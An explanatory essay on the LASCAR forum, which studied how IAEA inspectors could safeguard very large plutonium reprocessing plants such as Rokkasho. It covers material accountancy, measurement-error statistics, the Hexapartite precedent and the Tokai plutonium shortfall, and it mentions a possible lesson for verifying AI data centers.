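# The LASCAR forum: designing safeguards for large reprocessing plants, and what it suggests for AI data centers

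## Nuclear safeguards and reprocessing plants before 1988

LASCAR, the Large Scale Reprocessing Plant Safeguards forum, was a group of experts from five states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom that met from 1988 to 1992. It studied how inspectors could verify plutonium plants far larger than any the IAEA had safeguarded. The case also bears on whether states could design verification into very large AI data centers before building them. The forum's interest in early plant design came from two decades of difficulty at smaller plants.

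### What the IAEA verifies

The IAEA, an intergovernmental organization founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and applies safeguards, which are measures to check that states do not use it to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, a state that joins without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each plant's operator keeps accounts of inventories and flows, the state reports them, and IAEA inspectors check the reports against their own evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, compares this to an auditor's independent check of a bank's books.

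The obligation does not apply to the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They never promised under the treaty to give up weapons, so inspectors have no such promise to verify. All five have nonetheless made voluntary offers, under which each gives the IAEA a list of civil plants and the IAEA picks which ones to inspect. By 1995 it was picking only a few because it lacked the resources for more.

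Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs its own inspectorate under European law. Its inspectors cover all civil nuclear material in the member states, which at the time included France and Britain. The IAEA had learned what it knew about reprocessing at small plants, because the largest plants in the world belonged to nuclear-weapon states. A plant at Sellafield in England with a capacity of 1,500 tonnes of fuel a year had Euratom inspectors but no IAEA safeguards. The big American plants at Hanford and Savannah River served the weapons program and had no international inspectors.

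The standard safeguards agreement sets the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", which the IAEA has had to quantify. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium the figure is 8 kg, which is more than the finished weapon would contain because it allows for processing losses. Some critics want it lower. The US Department of Energy stated in 1994 that 4 kg could hypothetically be enough for one device, although the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the two figures are not directly comparable because the lower one leaves out processing losses.

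Timeliness depends on how fast a state could turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has every other component and facility ready. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, one to three weeks for plutonium as a nitrate solution or an oxide powder, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. A reprocessing plant turns spent fuel into plutonium nitrate or oxide, so it shortens the possible warning time from months to weeks.

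These thresholds rest on judgment as much as on physics. The IAEA aimed to detect the loss of one SQ in a year with 90 percent probability, but a state willing to wait could take the same amount more slowly. A weaker system might also deter, since even a 50 percent chance of exposure could put off a government that has much to lose. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no objective measure of the system's effectiveness exists, and that seems right. Arguments about whether a particular plant "can be safeguarded" are partly about what thresholds to require.

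### Inside a reprocessing plant

Reprocessing means dissolving spent reactor fuel and chemically separating its plutonium and uranium. The fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of metal-clad rods, and waits in a storage area. At this stage, inspectors can count and identify individual assemblies. They rely mainly on containment and surveillance (C/S), which uses seals, cameras and physical barriers to show whether anybody has moved or opened something.

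Machines then chop the assemblies into short pieces and drop them into hot nitric acid. The fuel dissolves, leaving behind the cut-up metal tubing, known as hulls, with a little nuclear material stuck to it. Inspectors can count assemblies, but once the fuel is a bulk liquid they depend on measurement, because a camera can show that a tank is in place but not how much plutonium it holds.

After clarification removes solids, the solution flows to the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the plant's first accurate measurement of plutonium. The operator bubbles air through tubes that dip into the liquid and uses the air pressure to determine the liquid's level and density. The tank's calibration converts level to volume. A laboratory analyzes a sample for plutonium concentration, and multiplying this by the volume gives the quantity of plutonium. Before this measurement, the figure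 for plutonium in the fuel comes from calculations at the reactor that produced it. The two figures seldom agree exactly, and safeguards specialists call the gap the shipper/receiver difference.

Next, chemical stages remove the fission products, the intensely radioactive by-products of fission in the reactor, and separate the uranium from the plutonium. Each is then purified in its own line. These steps run by remote control behind thick shielding, and the solution's composition and concentration change many times along the way. The plutonium comes out as a nitrate solution, which the operator measures again. Some plants then convert it to oxide powder and seal the powder in cans, which inspectors can once more monitor as individual items with cameras and seals.

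The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by dividing a plant into material balance areas, zones where every transfer in or out can be determined, as can the stock inside when necessary. A typical reprocessing plant has one area for fuel storage, chopping and dissolving, another for the chemical process, and a third for the product store. The expected stock in each area is the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. Any difference between this figure and the stock actually there is called material unaccounted for (MUF). Some MUF occurs even without theft, because instruments err and plutonium collects in pipes and at the bottom of tanks. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish ordinary discrepancies from theft.

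Plutonium is harder to steal early in the process. Just after dissolution, the liquid might hold only 2 grams of plutonium per liter, so a thief would need about 4,000 liters of dangerously radioactive solution to collect one SQ (8 kg). After purification, the same amount is concentrated and much easier to handle, which is why inspectors care so much about the product end of the line and about hidden routes that might bypass the measurement points.

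### What the earlier plants taught

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The United States had volunteered the fuel of two reactors as a test case, and inspectors followed it from manufacture through the reactor to reprocessing. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history written for the US Department of Energy, describes how modest these inspections were. Inspectors lived near the plant for two processing runs and came in when the operator made an important measurement. They mostly watched and recorded their own readings of the operator's instruments, which can expose a false entry in the operator's records but not a faulty or altered gauge.

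The pattern came from commercial practice at West Valley, where customers paid according to how much material the plant recovered, so utilities sent their own agents to witness measurements. Over the years, those agents went further than the IAEA had and began sending diluted samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA later did the same with its laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that inspectors needed more measurements of their own, and add that it took many years to move in that direction.

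Part of the delay lay in the technology, which was still crude, and part in the rules. West Valley was already running when the inspectors arrived, so nobody had asked what they might need. For plants built afterwards, a state had to send the IAEA a design information questionnaire, a form that describes the plant, its equipment and its flows. But it had to do so only six months before operation began. By then the builders had finished and were probably well into testing. Anything an inspector asked for, whether an extra sampling line or a camera mount, meant reopening a completed plant. (Today a state owes preliminary information as soon as it decides to build.)

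The next plant to receive regular IAEA inspection was at Karlsruhe in West Germany, and its small size made up for many of these problems. It ran from 1971 to 1990 and handled about 30 tonnes of fuel a year, producing around 300 kg of plutonium. Because the plant ran continuously, inspectors had to be on duty or on call at all hours, but they could learn their way around it, and its old-fashioned equipment helped. Pens traced the level of each tank on paper strip charts, so an inspector could see at a glance what the plant was doing. Inspectors copied out the record for 25 tanks by hand and several times used it to settle a discrepancy. The data belonged to the operator and had no protection against tampering, but the operator would have had to forge many charts consistently to fake it.

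At Karlsruhe, the IAEA also found that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so particles of undissolved fuel never entered the accounts. Cameras and charts would not have revealed this. Specialists suspected that the plutonium in these particles added to both the shipper/receiver difference and the MUF. The amounts were certainly very small, and nobody has managed to measure them properly. Nothing in the account suggests bad intent, but it shows that inspectors need to know a plant's daily routine in detail to interpret its figures.

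Barnwell, in South Carolina, was meant to be the first of the large plants. Its designers planned for it to process 5 tonnes of fuel a day over 200 to 250 days a year, or at least 1,000 tonnes annually. Safeguards would be harder there because of the plant's size and because it would run continuously. West Valley had worked in short campaigns. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) explains that an operator can run down or wash out the equipment between campaigns, which makes it far easier to take inventory. American laboratories used Barnwell to develop and test new instruments, and they discussed planned inspections with the IAEA at length. In 1977 a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States. The safeguards work continued until the site closed in 1983, but no IAEA inspector ever had to verify a plant of that size at full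 production.

That left Tokai, in Japan, which started up in the late 1970s and could process about 100 tonnes a year (90 in the Office of Technology Assessment's table). While the plant was running, the IAEA kept an inspector there on each of three daily shifts, and more for the monthly stocktaking. Tokai was also where governments first worked together to develop better safeguards tools. The United States and Japan issued a joint statement on reprocessing in 1977, and from 1978 to 1981 they ran the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Exercise (TASTEX) with France and the IAEA.

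*Experiences of Safeguards Technology Development in JAEA* (Japan Atomic Energy Agency; Tomikawa, 2016) lists the thirteen tasks. They covered underwater cameras and a crane monitor for the fuel receiving area, load cells to weigh the solution in the accountability tanks, and electronic pressure gauges to replace water-filled ones. One task developed tiny resin beads that take up material from a solution, so that samples could be sent to distant laboratories. Another tested a densitometer that measures plutonium concentration from how a solution absorbs X-rays. Tomikawa writes that Japan's nuclear developers worked on safeguards technology mainly to keep their own plants running, at a time of international negotiation.

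TASTEX produced good ideas, and early results were promising. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported an initial finding that much more frequent accounting in Tokai's process area would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and timeliness. But putting the ideas to work in a finished plant was slow. Tokai did not adopt the frequent accounting until 1991. An instrument that measured both plutonium concentration and isotopes reached the plant in July 1985, and field tests ran until 1988, seven years after TASTEX ended (Sprinkle, Shigeoka and Wachi, *Field Test of New TASTEX System for Plutonium Product Verification*).

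In 1987 the IAEA introduced a 28-item improvement plan for Tokai that would take about ten years and included some items left over from TASTEX. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plan showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that safeguards had not been a priority when the Japanese built or ran it, and that the IAEA had had almost no say in the early design. The first attempts to retrofit safeguards had proved unusable or inadequate. They write, for example, that data cables are nearly impossible to lay through a finished plant, and that an automatic sampling system inspectors could trust would have been too intrusive and too expensive to add. The IAEA had strongly recommended that the operator set the leftover hulls in cement, which would have put their plutonium out of practical reach and let inspectors stop tracking it. The operator did not, so the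 hulls stayed under safeguards.

Ehinger and Johnson call early dialogue with the designers the most valuable lesson of these years. The Tokai record supports them, with two reservations. First, earlier consultation would not have solved every problem, because when Tokai was built, its in-process instruments could not send data to a computer. Second, some retrofits worked. The tank-level monitoring that engineers added later was valuable to inspectors, despite its limitations. Early design could still have provided access points, cable routes and laboratory space for tools that did not yet exist.

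By then Japan had decided to build a commercial plant at Rokkasho, in the north of the country, to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year. That was eight times Tokai's throughput and more than twenty-five times Karlsruhe's. If its fuel yielded plutonium at Karlsruhe's rate of about 10 kg a tonne, Rokkasho would separate about 8,000 kg a year, or a thousand significant quantities. Measurement errors that hardly mattered at a small plant would grow with the flow. Japan, unlike Britain or France, had to accept IAEA safeguards on all of this material. The IAEA began to work on the problem in 1987 with no model for a plant of this size, and doubts abroad about whether it could manage led to the LASCAR forum. Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* records that the Japanese government began funding the forum in 1987.

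## How the LASCAR forum was organized and what it delivered

The forum grew out of a 1987 offer by Japan's government to give the IAEA funds beyond its regular budget for a review of the technology for safeguarding large reprocessing plants. According to Kurihara, who worked for the corporation that ran the Tokai plant, the purpose was to give the IAEA a basis for designing suitable safeguards systems. The forum first met in October 1988, though some accounts date it from 1987, the year of the offer.

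Japan set up the forum in response to the "political sensitivities" around a plant that would hold tons of separated plutonium, according to Shirley Johnson, an IAEA inspector who moved to Tokai in 1987. She made the comment in an interview with Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*.

The IAEA's *Annual Report for 1988* (1989) put the separated plutonium under its safeguards at 10.9 tonnes worldwide, excluding plutonium in reactor cores. Rokkasho's estimated annual output of 8 tonnes would equal nearly three quarters of that stock. The IAEA had about 185 staff-years of inspectors and assistants to cover 920 installations in 57 states. Scaling up the round-the-clock routine used at Tokai would have occupied much of the inspectorate, which is why descriptions of the forum's task nearly always pair "effective" safeguards with "efficient" ones.

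Johnson and Ehinger write that Japan paid a large part of the forum's costs. The other governments seem to have covered their own delegates. Britain's Department of Energy told Parliament that it had sent one official to the first meeting, in Tokyo, at a cost of about £2,900 (Hansard, 1989). At that price, sending three delegates to all nineteen sessions would have cost Britain about £165,000 over four years, so expense is unlikely to have kept any government away.

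Japan also lent the IAEA "cost-free experts", specialists paid by their own government. Johnson recalls that they joined the IAEA's Rokkasho team and served as its link to the Japanese operator and authorities. By her account, Japan later paid about 60 percent of the cost of the safeguards project at the plant.

### The members and their experience

The forum's five member states were France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to a 1991 paper from British Nuclear Fuels, *Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant*, each operated or intended to operate large reprocessing plants, or was developing safeguards techniques for them. The two inspectorates, the IAEA and Euratom, also took part. The Soviet Union and India also reprocessed fuel but were not members.

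The participants included plant operators as well as officials, according to *A Progress Report on LASCAR* (Jennekens and Someya, 1990). Johnson and Ehinger put the total at more than 50 experts from governments, laboratories and industry. Johnson remembers Australia also taking part, as a neighbor of Japan, but the lists from the time do not include it. She may have confused LASCAR with an earlier project on uranium enrichment plants, which did include Australia.

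The working papers stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which delegation contributed which idea. The experience each member could draw on is much clearer.

| Member | Plants and experience | Position during the forum |
|---|---|---|
| France | UP3, a large new plant at La Hague | Started UP3 in 1990 |
| United Kingdom | THORP, a large new plant at Sellafield, and an older plant beside it | Was still building THORP, which opened in 1994 |
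| West Germany | The small Karlsruhe plant and the design work for a large one at Wackersdorf | Lost Wackersdorf in 1989 and closed Karlsruhe in 1990 |
| Japan | Tokai and the plans for Rokkasho | Paid much of the forum's cost and needed an answer for Rokkasho |
| United States | National laboratories, the instruments tested at Barnwell, and TASTEX | Had no commercial reprocessing |
| Euratom | Inspection of civil plants in Britain and France | Knew large plants at first hand |
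| IAEA | Inspection at West Valley, Karlsruhe and Tokai | Was to receive the advice |

Johnson says that Rokkasho followed a French design similar to La Hague, so what the French had learned about running and measuring their own plants was especially relevant and needed little adaptation.

Germany's position changed soon after the forum opened, when the backers of its planned Wackersdorf plant abandoned it in 1989. Like Rokkasho, Wackersdorf would have been a large plant in a state without nuclear weapons, subject to full IAEA safeguards. A meeting record kept by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that Germany's representative spoke frankly about the effects of abandoning it. Germany stayed in LASCAR to the end, but Japan was now the only member planning a large plant that it would be obliged to open to the IAEA. Although the forum still covered large plants in general, the practical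 question had become what to do at Rokkasho.

### How the meetings worked

Senior officials met once a year in a plenary session to agree on LASCAR's general direction, with the chair rotating among host countries. Working groups did the detailed studies and met twice a year under permanent chairmen.

The working groups divided the subject at least partly by area of the plant. Working Group 2B, with a British chairman, studied chemical separation. It covered the process from just after the measurement in the input accountability tank to the point where the operator measures the final products. According to Jennekens and Someya, the forum looked at existing technology, development work then under way, and research still needed.

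The meetings moved between member countries. The experts met in Tokyo on 17–21 October 1988. They then met at Sellafield from 27 February to 3 March 1989 (Hansard, 1989). The third plenary was in Avignon, France, on 18–22 June 1990, and the fifth and last was in Japan in May 1992. Kurihara counts 19 sessions in all. Five were plenaries, which leaves 14 for the working groups. The Tokyo, Sellafield and Avignon meetings each ran from Monday to Friday. If the others were as long, the experts spent about 19 weeks in session over four years, in addition to the work they did at home.

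British parliamentary answers give the best public view of a national delegation. The Department of Energy's safeguards office promised to attend every meeting and expected two of its staff to spend time on the forum, according to Hansard. The Foreign Office confirmed in 1988 that it had sent nobody to Tokyo and committed no resources (Hansard, 1988). In July 1992 a minister reported eight meetings since June 1990 and said Britain had usually sent one official from the Department of Trade and Industry and two people from industry (Hansard, 1992).

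Britain, at least, treated LASCAR as a technical matter rather than a diplomatic one, and its industry delegates outnumbered its officials by two to one. The people who run a plant know what will work in it, but they also have an interest in measures that are cheap and do not interrupt production. A group in which they are so well represented may be slow to recommend anything else. It is unclear from the public record how far this happened.

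### What stayed confidential

The forum's members exchanged information on the understanding that it would remain confidential to them. In January 1989 an MP asked what the Tokyo meeting had discussed and whether the minister would place the British papers in the Commons Library. The minister described the forum's aims in one sentence and cited the confidentiality understanding. Another MP asked in May which papers Britain had presented and received much the same reply.

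The forum probably kept its papers closed for two reasons. Reprocessing companies have commercial secrets to protect, and some of their competitors took part in the forum. Drawings of a plutonium plant are also useful to anyone who wants to build one. Johnson and Ehinger mention both concerns in their later advice on handling design information. Operators might well have shared less if the papers had been open.

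But secrecy left other countries with little information. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review its operation every five years, and the next review was due in 1990. Asked in Hansard's *reprocessing plants* exchange whether LASCAR would report to them, the British government said the forum had not done so because its work was incomplete. It referred instead to a paper presented that July at the Los Angeles conference of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society. This was presumably the progress report by Jennekens, of the IAEA, and Someya, of Japan's Science and Technology Agency. The governments that would have to rely on the IAEA's findings about Rokkasho therefore had a conference paper, and waited two more years for the forum's conclusions.

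### The report of 1992

The forum completed its report and delivered it to the IAEA at the last plenary. The IAEA then published it as the *Report of the LASCAR Forum* (1992), and the British government put a copy in the Commons Library. Unlike the papers it was based on, the report was public.

Johnson and Ehinger, looking back in 2010, group the forum's main findings and recommendations into seven areas:

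1. The state and the operator should give the IAEA design information early, and inspectors should keep verifying it for the life of the plant.
2. Inspectors should use near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), which closes the material balance every few days or weeks, along with better measurements and unattended process monitoring.
3. Independent seals and cameras should preserve continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken assurance that verified material has not changed, with a double system where material is hard to reach.
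4. Where inspectors use the operator's instruments, they need authentication, or assurance that the data are genuine and complete.
5. Computers should collect and evaluate the data, and inspectors should have access to the operator's accountancy systems.
6. The plant should have a laboratory on site for the inspectorates' own samples.
7. The IAEA, the state and the operator should determine what further research and development they need.

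Most of this was familiar. TASTEX had already recommended solution monitoring and frequent accounting, and inspectors had been sending samples to their own laboratory for years. LASCAR added a joint statement, by the states and companies that knew most about reprocessing, of what a large plant should have from the start. An IAEA official who asked for a laboratory or an extra data line could now cite advice that Japan's own experts had helped write.

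According to Kurihara, the forum's main conclusion was that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at the large commercial plants due to operate in the 1990s. This conclusion is favorable but fairly modest. It does not establish that a given combination of techniques would reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within weeks at a plant handling 800 tonnes of fuel a year, or state what the techniques would cost.

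The people who reached this conclusion had a stake in it. France and Britain had billions invested in new plants, Japan was about to follow, and Japan was paying much of the bill for the forum. A finding that nobody could safeguard such plants would have been awkward for all three. The conclusion could still be right, since these governments also knew the most about the subject, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among experts with no stake in it would have been. Later experience also gives reason for caution. Johnson and Ehinger write that some measures proved more expensive and technically harder than the forum's members had expected.

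### Advice without binding force

LASCAR's task was to give the IAEA information and expert advice, which neither the IAEA nor any state had to follow. The IAEA negotiates the detailed terms of inspection for each plant with the state (and with Euratom, where Euratom has authority). These terms, such as where inspectors may go and what the operator must report, are set out in a document called a facility attachment.

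The IAEA negotiated facility attachments outside the forum. In 1988, the year LASCAR first met, it negotiated 31 new attachments and brought 18 updated ones into force. The texts agreed that year included one for the storage ponds of a large reprocessing plant in a nuclear-weapon state. When a member of Parliament asked whether the Tokyo meeting had discussed the arrangements for the existing reprocessing plant at Sellafield, the minister said that it had not, and that LASCAR was concerned with future plants.

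Keeping existing plants off the agenda probably made the discussion easier, because no delegation had to defend the safeguards it already had or fear that a colleague's suggestion would become a demand at its next negotiation. But it also meant that the experts' advice had to go through another set of talks before it changed anything.

Those talks had begun for Rokkasho by the time LASCAR started. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), written by engineers from the French company Orano and the plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), dates the first safeguards discussions with the IAEA to 1988. In 1991, a year before LASCAR ended, the IAEA set up a project office to design the plant's safeguards. The office had to fit its plans to the construction schedule and to what the IAEA, JNFL, Japan and other member states could afford. Johnson also recalls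 three-way discussions among the United States, Japan and the IAEA, which she says made everything move much faster.

The forum's advice therefore reached people who were already working on the plant, several of whom were forum members themselves. The Orano and JNFL paper confirms that the forum's findings were used in the safeguards at Rokkasho. Johnson and Ehinger say that the advice shaped the inspectors' approach much more than it shaped the building. Safeguards at the plant formally began on 31 March 2006, almost fourteen years after the last plenary.

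### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Governments had tried a more ambitious kind of forum a few years earlier, for plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin fast to separate lighter uranium from heavier uranium. The lighter kind is used in reactors and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. The main difficulty was access, because the design of the machines was a closely guarded secret and their owners did not want inspectors near them.

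In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA negotiator describes how the problem became acute. IAEA inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and were refused. He says they could stay outside, but from there they could not give any assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reconstructs the later negotiations from American, British and German government documents. He finds that such disputes, both among states and between states and inspectorates, had delayed an agreed approach for more than a decade.

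The project was named for the six governments that negotiated between 1979 and 1983. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, partners in the enrichment company Urenco, were joined by the United States, Japan and Australia. Two inspectorates, the IAEA and Euratom, also took part. Four of the six states and both inspectorates later participated in LASCAR, so many of the reprocessing forum's members knew this recent precedent well.

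The two bodies differed most in what they produced. The Hexapartite project agreed on a single model approach, the IAEA's first for centrifuge plants, which gave inspectors limited access to the sensitive areas. The participating states also made diplomatic commitments to accept this approach at their current and future centrifuge plants. Britain and the United States did so too, although the treaty did not require either to accept safeguards. LASCAR asked for no comparable commitments, so France and Britain could help write its advice without promising to apply any of it at UP3 or THORP.

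Getting that far was hard. At first it was unclear whether the governments would even agree to talk, partly because other governments wondered whether the United States wanted to safeguard enrichment abroad or prevent it. A former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, not a laboratory scientist, led the American delegation. Walker shows that the three Urenco partners struggled throughout the first year to agree on a position. By late 1981 the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo on their own. Walker thinks the partnership was still worth having, because the three countries' joint control of the technology and the access they finally accepted did more to limit proliferation than a separate Dutch deal would have. But he warns that such joint ventures can make safeguards harder to negotiate.

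No comparable quarrel is on record for LASCAR, perhaps partly because its papers are confidential. Historians know about the Hexapartite disputes only because governments later released their files. More likely, LASCAR had less to fight over. The centrifuge negotiators had to settle whether inspectors could enter, but Japan had already accepted that the IAEA would inspect Rokkasho, so the LASCAR experts only had to discuss how. They also weren't giving up anything at plants of their own.

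A firm commitment did not remove the need for talks about individual plants. In 1985 the former IAEA negotiator was still working on how to put the Hexapartite agreement into practice. Around the same time, the United States and the IAEA were negotiating the facility attachment for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. According to one American delegate, the trust the two sides had built during the project was still fragile.

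## Why measurement alone could not verify a large plant

The main obstacle for the LASCAR experts was measurement error. At a plant that handles several tonnes of plutonium a year, small errors can add up to more than the amount needed for a bomb, so a state could take that much without falsifying any records.

### How large a loss has to be

Inspectors traditionally calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) once a year:

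MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

A plant's accounts can show a surplus or a shortage of plutonium even when none has been diverted. Tokai's accounts for 2005 showed a surplus of 0.6 kg, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power.

The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, describes how large these discrepancies usually are. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

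σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

At a large plant, receipts and shipments matter most, because the amount of material that flows through in a year is many times the amount in the process at any moment. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing is missing, material unaccounted for (MUF) will be within one standard deviation (σ) of zero 68 percent of the time.

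Inspectors then have to choose a threshold above which they will investigate. In the Office of Technology Assessment's analysis, a threshold of 1.645σ keeps false alarms to 5 percent, because 5 percent of a normal curve lies above that point. If somebody has taken an amount d, the curve keeps its shape but centers on d instead of zero. If d equals the threshold, MUF has an even chance of exceeding it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, d must be another 1.645σ higher, or 3.29σ in all. The IAEA's target of 90 percent requires 2.93σ.

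Smaller thefts might still be detected. With the same threshold, a loss of one σ has a 26 percent chance of setting off the alarm, and a loss of two σ has a 64 percent chance. If inspectors halved the threshold, they could look for losses half as large, but they would catch only 79 percent of them, and false alarms would rise to 21 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that inspectors who face so many false alarms might stop taking alarms seriously. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, thinks more false alarms would be acceptable, since the public has put up with them at airports since 2001. But airport staff can clear most alarms in minutes, while some discrepancies at plutonium plants have taken years to resolve.

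### An 800-tonne plant

The Office of Technology Assessment applied this rule to a plant of Rokkasho's size. If the plant processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and the fuel contains 0.8 percent plutonium, it handles 6,400 kg of plutonium a year. This is less than the 8,000 kg often quoted for Rokkasho because the 0.8 percent is an average that includes some fuel from heavy-water reactors. An overall error of 1 percent is 64 kg, so the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95 percent probability is about 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities (SQ). Measurements five times as precise would reduce this to about 42 kg, which is still 5 SQ.

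The table compares these results with those for smaller plants and the British THORP plant. The last column applies the same rule in reverse to find the chance that one annual balance would detect a loss of 8 kg.

| Plant | σ | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes a year, 1% error (Karlsruhe's size) | 2.4 kg | 8 kg (1 SQ) | 95% |
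| 100 tonnes a year, 1% error (Tokai's size) | 8 kg | 26 kg (3 SQ) | 26% |
| 800 tonnes a year, 1% error | 64 kg | 211 kg (26 SQ) | 6% |
| 800 tonnes a year, 0.2% error | 12.8 kg | 42 kg (5 SQ) | 15% |
| THORP, design estimate | 6.7 kg | 22 kg (almost 3 SQ) | 33% |

Instruments that would work well at Karlsruhe are nearly useless at a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. There, they would have a 6 percent chance of detecting the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb, barely higher than the 5 percent chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

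The THORP estimate comes from a 1987 paper by R. D. Marsh and colleagues. They expected a σ of about 6.7 kg for the annual balance if the operator first washed out the plant. That would be less than 0.1 percent of the plutonium in 1,200 tonnes of fuel, the plant's annual capacity. They called this a design target that the plant might not achieve, and other specialists expected larger errors. James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated the agency's research on reprocessing safeguards, reviewed the estimates in Physics and Society (1990). They ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 percent for a large plant. His best guess was 0.3 percent, which gave a detectable loss of about 75 kg.

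To detect 8 kg of plutonium with 95 percent probability, an 800-tonne plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.04 percent of its plutonium throughput. Chemical titration, one of the most accurate laboratory methods, has an error of 0.05 to 0.1 percent under good conditions. That is only the error in a sample's concentration, and the error in the tank's volume adds to it.

Measuring many batches doesn't solve this problem, because only random errors cancel. Systematic errors, or biases, affect every batch in the same direction, as when a badly calibrated tank gives the wrong volume each time the operator fills it. Specialists had set target values for laboratories, and for one instrument that measures plutonium in the input solution these were 0.6 percent for random error and 0.3 percent for bias. If a plant measures 400 equal batches a year, the random error in the total shrinks by a factor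 of 20, the square root of 400, to 0.03 percent, or about 2 kg. The bias remains 0.3 percent, or 19 kg.

Actual biases were worse than that. IAEA experts reported in 1993 that solution measurements in reprocessing plants still had biases above 1 percent, ten times the target. Inspectors often did not know σ well either, because the data on measurement errors were incomplete or poor. Much of what specialists knew came from tests in which the best analysts gave special attention to clean samples, and routine measurements of radioactive solutions may have larger errors. Inspectors who overestimate σ will miss real losses, and those who underestimate it will get too many false alarms. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, inspectors therefore rarely had firm grounds for challenging an operator's figures.

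### The Accountancy Verification Goal

The IAEA knew that its instruments could not always meet the 8 kg goal, and for years it also used a looser standard, the Accountancy Verification Goal. This was 8 kg or 3.3 percent of the plant's annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3 percent is a measurement error of 1 percent multiplied by 3.3. The two standards were the same for plants that processed up to 30 tonnes of fuel a year, so the difference mattered little while most safeguarded plants were small.

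At Rokkasho it would have been very large. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 1990 that the goal for the plant would be 246 kg, more than 30 SQ. Lovett gave 250 kg for a plant that processed 4 tonnes a day. Both figures use the same formula as the 211 kg above but are higher because they assume more plutonium in the fuel.

Lovett wrote that the 1 percent error reflected what instruments could do in the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s the IAEA decided not to update it, arguing that a stricter goal would penalize operators for measuring well. The odd result was that inspectors searched the operator's records for false entries as small as 8 kg, while measurement error at a large plant could hide a loss of 250 kg even if the records were honest.

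The IAEA dropped the goal from its revised criteria in 1991. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA had recognized that a plant could meet the goal and still lose well over one SQ in a year without detection. Lyman suggests that the IAEA made the change to hide an embarrassing number, and he points out that in 2001 it still expected an error of 1 percent when closing a balance at a reprocessing plant. There was a good case for dropping the goal, since a standard based on what instruments can do is a poor guide to whether a plant is secure. But outsiders could see from the goal how much plutonium might go missing unnoticed, and they could not see this from the criteria that replaced it.

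Those criteria mostly list tasks, such as checking records, counting items and examining seals. An inspector can complete every task at a plant where nobody could detect the loss of 8 kg. Lovett complained that the IAEA revised the criteria each year to suit its budget and then reported that its safeguards were effective.

### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 Japan's science ministry announced that the Tokai plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was nearly 3 percent of the total, or almost 26 SQ. The ministry denied that anyone had taken any plutonium.

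An official 2003 paper for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission identifies the 206 kg as the accumulated shipper/receiver difference, which means it was not MUF. That difference depends partly on reactor operators' calculations, so some of the plutonium that newspapers treated as having disappeared from the plant may never have existed.

In April the ministry reduced the figure to 59 kg. According to the Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), about 106 kg had gone into high-level liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed, and 12 kg was probably stuck to the leftover fuel tubes. Together these account for the 147 kg reduction. According to the official paper, the remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, a reasonable amount given the errors of measurement and calculation.

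That is plausible only if most of the error was bias. Tokai processed about 270 kg of plutonium a year on average, so a random error of 1 percent would be under 3 kg a year. Over 25 years such errors would partly cancel and come to about 14 kg, less than a quarter of the actual remainder. A persistent bias is quite likely because, according to the ministry, the plutonium a reactor produces is hard to estimate. Lyman also doubts that the explained amounts can be as exact as they look, since nobody can precisely measure the plutonium in waste and fuel tubes.

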